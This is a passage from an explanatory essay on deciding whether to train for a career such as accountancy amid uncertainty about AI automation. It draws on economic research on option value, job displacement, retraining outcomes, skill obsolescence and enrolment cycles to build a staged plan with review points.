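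The economist Stange applies this reasoning to real students in *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*. Among American men, lifetime earnings after tuition hardly rose with the first three years of college, then jumped with the fourth. If people knew in advance what college would be like, almost nobody would stop partway. Yet 28% of male high-school graduates had started college and left before completing a fourth year.

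In 1993 the economist Joseph Altonji argued that students don't know beforehand how hard they will find it to graduate, and that enrolling lets them find out. Someone who drops out may have lost money and still have been right to enroll.

Stange estimated what this is worth by fitting a model of year-by-year choices to the college transcripts of a group of US men. He then simulated what the same men would do if they had to choose their final level of education before enrolling. The average high-school graduate would have paid $14,900 in 1992 dollars to be able to decide as they went along, which was 14% of the total value of being able to attend college. Students of moderate ability would have paid up to $25,000, and those of the lowest ability almost nothing. The last column of the table above shows the same pattern.

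About 60% of the option value came from what students learned in their first year. This makes sense, because stopping later saves them less.

The estimate depends on the model, which assumes that students can borrow freely. A small change of circumstances that hit a student with no money would therefore look the same in the model as a large one. In other versions of the model, the option value is between 12% and 19% of the total. The men were also learning about their own grades, tastes and job offers. Nobody has made a similar estimate for students who are waiting to see what AI will do to their profession.

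Other research has found further ways to limit the risk. *The Option Value of Human Capital* notes that graduates can also take a job that doesn't need a degree, so the worst outcome is less bad than a comparison of average salaries implies. *Option Value and Transitions in a Model of Postsecondary Education* treats two-year colleges as the cheap first stage and predicts that abolishing them would cut total enrolment by 6%.

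Stopping needn't be final either. *College timing endowment* uses a long-running US survey in which people went from college to work and back 1.7 times on average, and 16% of those with a bachelor's degree finished it after age 30. A student who leaves after a year because trainee jobs are scarce could return if hiring recovers, provided the course still accepts their credits.

### Planned happenstance

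Option value explains why keeping a choice open can be worthwhile, but it assumes that the person already knows the choices. The psychologist John Krumboltz was more interested in unplanned opportunities. In his theory of planned happenstance, which he developed from 1995 to the early 2000s, chance events are a normal part of a career, and people can prepare to use them. Tahatū Career Navigator's *Krumboltz’s theory of planned happenstance*, a guide from the New Zealand government, lists five skills for doing so: curiosity, persistence, flexibility, optimism and a willingness to take risks.

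According to careers.govt.nz, Krumboltz thought indecision was sensible because it leaves room to benefit from unexpected events. For the applicant, this might mean helping a local firm test an AI bookkeeping tool without knowing whether the work would lead to a job.

The evidence that this improves careers is thin. *Planning for Happenstance* (Vo, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues, 2021) describes a 90-minute workshop for 45 people, mostly medical teachers who advise students. Participants' agreement that indecision can be a form of open-mindedness rose from 3.5 to 4.6 on a five-point scale. But they gave the earlier rating from memory after the workshop, and nobody followed their students' careers. The idea for the workshop came from interviews with 24 physicians, who often credited luck for their careers. The interviews didn't include people whom bad luck had kept out of medicine.

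*The Ability to Manage Unexpected Events and the Vocational Identity* reports that young people with a more developed sense of their working identity score higher on the five skills. The skills may help people develop that identity, or people who are already settled may find it easier to feel curious and optimistic.

The theory also gives no rule for choosing between two of its skills, persistence and flexibility. The applicant could justify continuing after a bad year as persistence or leaving as flexibility, so they still need to decide in advance what would count as a reason to stop.

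### What career advisers now recommend

The fullest advice on careers and AI comes from 80,000 Hours, a charity that Todd co-founded to help people find careers that do good. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, written in 2025, argues that automation lowers the value of the skills AI has but raises the value of the skills needed alongside it. It looks for skills with as many as possible of four features:

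- AI finds them hard, often because the work is messy and takes a long time to judge.
- People need them to put AI to use, such as specifying a project or checking the results.
- They produce something people would buy much more of if it were cheaper.
- Other people can't learn them quickly.

Partial automation helped bank tellers before more thorough automation hurt them. Cash machines cut the number of tellers per US branch from 21 to 13, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Total teller employment rose for two decades, peaked in 2008 and then fell as customers moved online.

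Accountancy does badly on the third feature where demand is fixed, as with yearly tax returns and audits. 80,000 Hours expects routine accounting to become more automated, leaving possibly fewer accountants to handle complex cases. It advises new graduates to look for ways around entry-level office jobs, such as working at a small, growing organisation where they can manage something early.

The first feature, length, has become outdated fastest. When the article came out, AI could do software tasks that took a person about an hour. It can now do week-long ones, so length alone no longer gives much protection. The need for judgement still gives some, so the advice to look for "messy" work may have been more useful than the advice about length.

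Such advice can quickly become outdated. The charity itself told people to learn to code about ten years ago, just before demand for data scientists took off, and now says the prospects for coding are much more uncertain.

#### Should people act on the shortest timelines?

Some people who expect AI to take over AI research within one to four years advise against long preparation, such as a six-year PhD. They recommend trying small experiments and revisiting the plan every few months. Anthropic's Jack Clark has estimated a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028.

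Todd takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think everybody should bet on it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2026, he set out three timelines, from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau, and argued that the right one to plan around depends partly on career stage. A senior government official can do a lot about AI in the next two years, while a new graduate usually can't and may have more influence later.

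Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each timeline by both its probability and how much you could achieve if it came true. Forethought is writing about people who want to make AI go well, but the same reasoning works for someone who mainly needs a salary. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028 and wipes out office pay so fast that every course the applicant could take is worth nothing. Even if that future were quite likely, it would give no reason to prefer one course to another, though it would be a strong reason to spend less on courses and save more.

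The applicant's earlier regret table differed because switching early helped a great deal if AI progressed quickly. The short timeline should carry extra weight only if the applicant has something useful to switch to.

#### Trades and regulated professions

A popular alternative is to learn a manual trade. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that robots still struggle in unpredictable surroundings, and that trades aren't being replaced as fast as purely digital work. Todd accepts the point about robots but, in the same interview, argues that it makes little sense for a student who could go into consulting to become a plumber. Office jobs pay much more now, so it could be a long time before plumbing pays better.

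If an office job pays 80,000 a year and its pay falls 3% annually, while a plumbing job pays 60,000 and its pay rises 3% annually, the two jobs pay the same after about five years. The plumber's total earnings catch up after about ten.

This comparison assumes the student gets the office job. The US payroll data suggest that young people in exposed occupations have lost ground at the hiring stage. If those who miss out earn 40,000, someone with less than a 50% chance of getting the office job would earn more on average as a plumber from the first year. Todd does think the case for physical skills has become stronger for people who were already undecided between college and a trade. The accountancy applicant should find out how likely they are to get a trainee post before comparing salaries.

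The Lowy Institute also sees safety in regulated professions such as medicine, law and engineering, where mistakes have serious consequences and people adopt new technology cautiously. It expects workplaces to be "evolving rather than disappearing". On that view, the applicant could keep their plan while learning to use AI well.

The two sources disagree most clearly about medicine. The Lowy Institute finds it attractive because it is regulated, while 80,000 Hours advises caution about it, and about PhDs, because the training is long. In the payback formula, regulation lowers h, the yearly chance of losing the premium, and long training increases the delay. If h is 5%, the premium keeps 85% of its value after a two-year course and 53% after an eight-year one. If h is 15%, it keeps 70% and 24%. Medicine would therefore need to be much safer than accountancy, or much better paid, to make up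 for the extra years.

By the same reasoning, 80,000 Hours doesn't generally object to one or two years of training, and it thinks most students should still finish college. It usually advises against dropping out without an offer of paid work. The accountancy course is reasonable by that standard, though it leads to the kind of entry-level job that 80,000 Hours worries about.

### A plan for the applicant

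The applicant can now put dates on the staged plan. Suppose the part-time course takes three years from autumn 2027, costs 20,000 a year in fees and lost pay, and still adds 10,000 a year to their earnings afterwards. At each review, only the money they have yet to spend matters, and qualification is a year closer. The premium therefore has to survive for less and less time to justify continuing:

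| Review | Cost still to pay | Highest acceptable yearly chance of losing the premium | Continue if the premium will probably still exist in | If not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2027, before enrolling | 60,000 | 8.7% | Autumn 2035 | Stay in the present job and look again in a year |
| Summer 2028 | 40,000 | 14.6% | Summer 2033 | Use the first year towards bookkeeping, payroll or finance-software work |
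| Summer 2029 | 20,000 | 32% | End of 2031 | Look for a post open to part-qualified accountants |

The limits are slightly too strict because they are calculated as if all the remaining cost were due when the next year of study begins. They also show why the early reviews deserve the most effort, since news that would be a good reason not to enrol in 2027 may not be enough to justify quitting in 2029.

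Between now and summer 2027, the applicant can carry out the cheap first stage. They could take one introductory module in the evenings and try a practice month-end close with a current AI agent to see how much is left for a person to do. They could also ask several local firms how many trainees they hired in each of the last three years and how many they expect to hire in 2028. The most valuable result would be a training contract, especially if the employer shares the cost.

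The two triggers set earlier apply throughout. If AI reaches 50% on *APEX-Accounting*, the next review moves forward. If local junior posts fall by a third, the applicant doesn't pay for more study without a job offer. Stange's results suggest that the applicant's own exam marks and whether they like the work are also worth considering, especially in the first year. An applicant focused on AI could easily overlook poor marks or dislike of the work as reasons to leave.

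The plan should also allow for good news. If the applicant passes the first year, has a training contract and sees local hiring hold up, they could switch to full-time study in 2028 and qualify sooner. That would give them more experience before firms adopt AI widely.

An exit point is useful only to someone who can afford to take it. Before giving up any pay, the applicant should have savings for at least six months of living costs, and should not spend them on fees. The exact number of months is a judgement, but without savings they might have to accept the first job available when they need time to look. If paying for the second year would reduce their savings below that amount, they should delay it, even if the forecasts look good.

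After qualifying, the applicant should continue the yearly review, but use it to decide which parts of the job are worth getting better at instead of whether to train. Complex cases, advice to clients and responsibility for checking AI's work all look safer than routine bookkeeping.

### How the plan changes with age

A school-leaver choosing a degree faces a longer delay than the applicant, but can usually put off more of the decision. A broad business or economics degree, with accountancy options near the end, keeps several careers open at little extra cost. The end of the first year is the most useful time to leave. By the final year, the remaining cost is so small that finishing is usually worthwhile even if the outlook for accountants has worsened, particularly if employers in other fields also want graduates. Students can also use summer jobs to learn things about hiring that lectures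 can't teach them.

For a 42-year-old with 25 working years left, age barely changes the payback calculation, but losing a higher salary while retraining matters more. If that raises the cost of full-time retraining from 60,000 to 90,000 for the same premium, the limit on h falls from 13.7% to 8.1%, even before allowing for the delay. An internal move or an employer-funded course avoids most of that cost. Someone who already works as an accountant also starts from a stronger position than the applicant, because employment among older workers in exposed US jobs hasn't fallen behind as it has among younger ones.

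Short courses can pay off at any age, even if the benefit is brief. A course that costs 3,000 and adds 2,000 a year to earnings pays off as long as the yearly rate of losing that premium is below about 64%. At that rate, the premium has a median life of little more than a year. A mid-career accountant can therefore reasonably take a course in supervising this year's AI tools without expecting the skill to last. This assumes that the course delivers the premium it promises, which depends on the evidence about retraining.

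Someone five years from retirement can't recover 60,000 from a premium of 10,000 a year, even if AI never affects the job. Someone with eight years left could, but only if the yearly chance of losing the premium were below 4.6%. People this close to retirement will usually do better to save the money and take only short courses that help in their present job. Their main risk is losing their last few years of salary, so the useful test is whether they could still afford to retire if the job ended three years early.

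## What studies of retraining and job loss add

The staged plan assumes that people can leave an occupation when its prospects worsen, retrain and earn a reasonable living elsewhere. Economists have followed many people who had to do this, mostly after layoffs unrelated to AI.

### What a layoff costs

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, studied people in Pennsylvania who left shrinking firms between 1980 and 1986. All had worked for their firm for at least six years by 1980. The firms had lost at least 30% of their staff, so most of these people had probably lost their jobs rather than chosen to leave. The table compares the average yearly earnings, in 1987 dollars, of those who left in late 1981 and of people who stayed with one employer throughout.

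| Period | Left in late 1981 | Kept their jobs | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

By 1986 the gap had grown by about $5,200 a year, or 24% of what the displaced workers used to earn. A before-and-after comparison would show a loss of only $2,100, because it leaves out the raises they missed.

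Across everyone in the study, the loss after five years was about 25% of earlier earnings. Even people who found work in the same industry lost a lot. The estimate leaves out the quarter of leavers who had no later earnings on record. Including them would add about 15 percentage points to the loss, but some were missing from the records only because they had moved to another state or become self-employed.

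How much workers lose also depends on the state of the economy. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used US records from 1974 to 2008 to add up men's lost earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff, discounted at 5% a year. The men lost 1.4 years' worth of their pre-layoff earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%.

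In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) studied layoffs in Washington State during the Great Recession and found that most of the lost earnings came from lower hourly pay. Only 17% of the loss came from losing an employer that paid everyone well. Jacobson and colleagues suggest other reasons, including skills that are worth most to one firm. An accountant's knowledge of particular clients is one such skill.

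These losses fell on established workers. The accountancy applicant would have little seniority to lose in 2029, so the figures apply more to someone who has been an accountant for 15 years.

### Moving before the layoff

Workers who wait to be laid off can lose earnings even before the job ends. In Pennsylvania, the displaced workers' earnings began to fall behind a year or two before they left, for reasons such as lost overtime and temporary layoffs. Layoffs are also more common when the economy is weak, and workers laid off then lose more earnings.

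Suppose an accountant earns 50,000 a year. At the rates Davis and von Wachter found, a layoff would cost 70,000 in good times and 140,000 in bad times. If moving now costs 25,000 and would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a layoff is above 36% in good times (25 ÷ 70) or 18% in bad times (25 ÷ 140). If moving would prevent only half the loss, both thresholds double.

Half may be closer to the truth, because someone who moves voluntarily also gives up seniority and knowledge of the firm. Voluntary movers don't usually suffer lasting losses, but many of them leave for a better job, so their experience is a poor guide for someone who leaves out of fear.

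The Pennsylvania results suggest that people already in work could also watch how their pay compares with that of similar workers elsewhere. This comparison gave a year or two of warning in Pennsylvania, about as long as the applicant would need to change occupation.

### Whether retraining pays

Card, Kluve and Weber (2015), in *What Works?*, combined the results of many evaluations of government programmes meant to help people into work. On average, the programmes had almost no effect at first, but the effects were better two or three years after people finished, especially for programmes that built skills. Women gained more than men, and the long-term unemployed gained more than average.

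The delay is awkward for a staged plan, because someone who judges a course by their pay in the first year may give up just before it starts to help. A pay premium that starts three years late is also worth about a third less, assuming a 3% discount rate and a 10% yearly chance of losing the premium.

Sector-based programmes, which screen applicants and then train them for particular jobs in one industry, do much better than the average programme. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers and found lasting earnings gains of 12–34%. Much of the gain came from moving people into better-paid industries. People who would not pass the screening might gain less.

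The US programme Trade Adjustment Assistance offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Some officials who decided cases were more lenient than others, so approval depended partly on chance. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) used this element of chance to estimate the programme's effect. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

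*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studies people whose old jobs were highly exposed to AI. A later version covers 1.9 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2024. Hyman and colleagues compared trainees with similar people who received only help looking for a job. For trainees from exposed occupations, the benefit of training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. The researchers attribute this mainly to trainees moving into less exposed work.

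AI-exposed workers who trained for more AI-intensive jobs had earnings gains 29% smaller than those who took more general training, according to the abstract of the paper's first version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025). Even so, workers from 25–40% of occupations earned more after moving to more AI-intensive work.

These results may not apply to professionals. The most common exposed jobs in the sample were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025). An accountant who retrains gives up a higher salary than a cashier does. The trainees may also have been more motivated than the people who only looked for a job, which would make the training look more effective than it was.

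The studies' findings on timing also appear to conflict. Card and colleagues found that programmes were more likely to show benefits in a recession, but the first version of the AI study found that the gains came mostly from years when employers were short of workers. The programmes and trainees differed, so both findings could be right. Neither is a good reason for the applicant to time a course by the state of the economy.

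### How fast technical skills lose value

Even when training pays at first, the advantage may shrink. In *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, Deming and Noray (2018) found that the extra pay from a degree in an applied STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) subject, such as computer science, falls by more than half in the first ten years of work. Many graduates in these subjects leave STEM jobs.

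In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) used online job advertisements to measure how the skills employers asked for changed between 2007 and 2019. They describe the return to experience as a race between learning on the job and old skills going out of date. In fast-changing occupations, more of what people know becomes obsolete, so their pay grows more slowly with age. The earnings premium declined rapidly for business degrees as well as for computing and engineering degrees.

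A premium that halves in ten years shrinks by about 7% a year. In the payback formula, this is the same as adding 7 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing the premium. With a 5% yearly chance of loss, a premium of 10,000 a year was worth 125,000. With the shrinkage added, it is worth about 67,000, which barely covers a 60,000 course.

The job advertisements are from before ChatGPT, and AI may have made skills go out of date faster since then. But the shrinking premium is an average over whole degrees, and some parts of a course stay useful longer than others. For example, knowing how to judge whether a company's accounts make sense should stay useful longer than knowing this year's software.

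### Why following today's pay can backfire

A skill can also lose value because too many people learn it at once. Richard Freeman described this pattern in 1976 in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*. When engineers' pay rises, more students enrol. They graduate about four years later, which pushes pay down. Fewer students then enrol, which leads to a shortage about four years after that. The pattern is called a cobweb because of the shape it makes on a graph of supply and demand.

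To see how it works, suppose that every 1% of extra pay raises enrolment by 2%, and that every 1% of extra graduates lowers starting pay by 0.4%. A sudden rise in demand then puts pay 10% above its normal level:

| Starting pay when students enrol | Graduates four years later | Starting pay when they graduate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% above normal | 20% above normal | 8% below normal |
| 8% below normal | 16% below normal | 6.4% above normal |
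| 6.4% above normal | 12.8% above normal | 5.1% below normal |

In this example, the swings shrink because 2 × 0.4 is less than 1. A student would do best by enrolling whenever pay is low.

That strategy works only if other students don't look ahead. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, agreed that enrolment responds strongly to career prospects, but found that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fits the US data. If students can see a surplus coming, fewer of them enrol, so there is less to gain from doing the opposite of everyone else. But if students all believe the same wrong forecast, they could still produce a surplus or a shortage.

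Most occupations don't follow the cobweb pattern. Kuehn and Salzman explain that engineering does because its long, fixed curriculum delays the supply of new engineers, and firms can't easily use anyone else. Accountancy has a similar delay, since qualifying takes years. But a firm that is short of trainees may increasingly be able to use AI instead of raising pay, so people who train as accountants would be less likely to benefit from a shortage.

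### The fall in computing enrolment

US computing degrees may now be going through a similar cycle. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose 6.2%. The final figures are due in January.

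It was the second large fall in a row. Goldman Sachs found drops of more than 10% in computer science and in computer programming in 2025–26, and interpreted them as a response to AI (Fortune, 2026). But the Clearinghouse attributed an earlier fall to fewer international students as well as AI (Michigan Public, 2026).

Students don't seem to be avoiding every subject that AI affects. Light (2026) used course records from more than 1,000 US colleges in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* Between 2022–23 and 2025–26, enrolment fell by about 1.5% for each standard deviation of extra exposure to AI, roughly the difference between sociology and computer science. AI may both put students off by lowering the pay they expect and attract them by making the coursework easier, and Light can't separate the two effects with these data.

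The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found that enrolment in the most exposed degrees was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in subjects such as engineering more than made up for the fall in computing. But five of those eight years came before ChatGPT, so the increase is weak evidence about how students have reacted to it.

Computing enrolment has fallen before, in the late 1980s and after the dot-com crash, and it recovered both times, according to the Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*. The cobweb model would predict a shortage of graduates around 2030, but only if employers still want about as many junior programmers as before. If AI has permanently reduced that demand, the students who now avoid the subject are making the right choice.

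The number of graduates could fall by much more than 12%, because total enrolment includes students who chose the subject years ago. MarketWatch (2026) reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in the final year and 34 in the year below, a drop of 53%. Carleton is small, so its numbers may not be typical. If the number of graduates halved nationally, a one-third fall in junior posts would still leave each graduate with a better chance of a job than before, but a two-thirds fall would leave them with a worse one.

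### How AI forecasts change career choices

In October 2025, 42% of US bachelor's students had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI, and 13% said they had changed, according to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*. The respondents came from a panel that people choose to join. Gallup didn't ask which subjects the students who switched had moved to, so some may have moved towards AI.

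Medical students have had longer to react. *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* (Ridley) describes a US survey in which one in six said that worry about AI had stopped them from making radiology their first choice. *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology* found that about 28% of those surveyed said AI made them less likely to consider the specialty. Radiology training places in the US were still increasing in 2025, so some students may have given up a good career because of a forecast that came true only in part.

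People can be wrong about why they made a choice, so experiments are more convincing than surveys. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment that gave some German tax advisers information about how much of their work machines could automate. The information raised the share who planned further training for their staff by about 5 percentage points, from 76%. Most respondents preferred training and new tools within their own field to a drastic career change. This is mildly encouraging for the applicant, who would be applying to similar firms. But these were only plans, and a firm that trains its current staff may still hire fewer juniors.

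Researchers have registered two similar experiments with people who are still choosing a field, but neither has results yet. One, *Adapting to AI*, will use university records to check whether students who learn how AI is changing occupations choose different majors.

Students who want to avoid work exposed to AI also have to decide which projection to trust. Steele and Cruz compared six projections of how exposed each occupation is in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) and found that they differed markedly. The researchers averaged four of the six with a projection of their own, and healthcare jobs had the best combination of high pay and low exposure. The average could still mislead if all five projections share a mistake. And if many students follow the same advice, they may create a surplus of healthcare workers, particularly as enrolment in health subjects is already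 growing.

### If AI affects many occupations at once

Most of the people in these studies lost their jobs while work was still available elsewhere in the economy. Losses after layoffs were twice as large when unemployment was high, so they would probably be at least as large as in these studies if AI affected many occupations at once.

The retraining results are less likely to hold, because a few million trainees moving into an industry would lower its pay, while a few hundred would not. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* counts 34.7 million US workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI. If a tenth of them retrained in one year, there would be about 3.5 million trainees, nearly twice the number of training periods that Hyman and colleagues found in 13 years.

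Of the 34.7 million workers, 23.9 million score above the median on an index of how well they could handle a change of job, while 3.3 million are both highly exposed and badly placed to adapt. But some of the advantages that help one person find a new job would help less if millions of similar people were looking at the same time.

The better results for training during recessions may not apply to job losses from AI either. Employers usually start hiring again after a recession, so people who trained during it have jobs to apply for. If AI permanently reduced demand for office work, other occupations would have to grow enough to employ the trainees.

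Skills would still go out of date, perhaps faster, and courses would still take years. There would also be more reason to move early, because the first people to move face less competition. But moving early helps only if they find work that AI won't affect soon afterwards. For a mid-career accountant, moving to a different role while the firm is still hiring looks safer than starting a course after a wave of layoffs.
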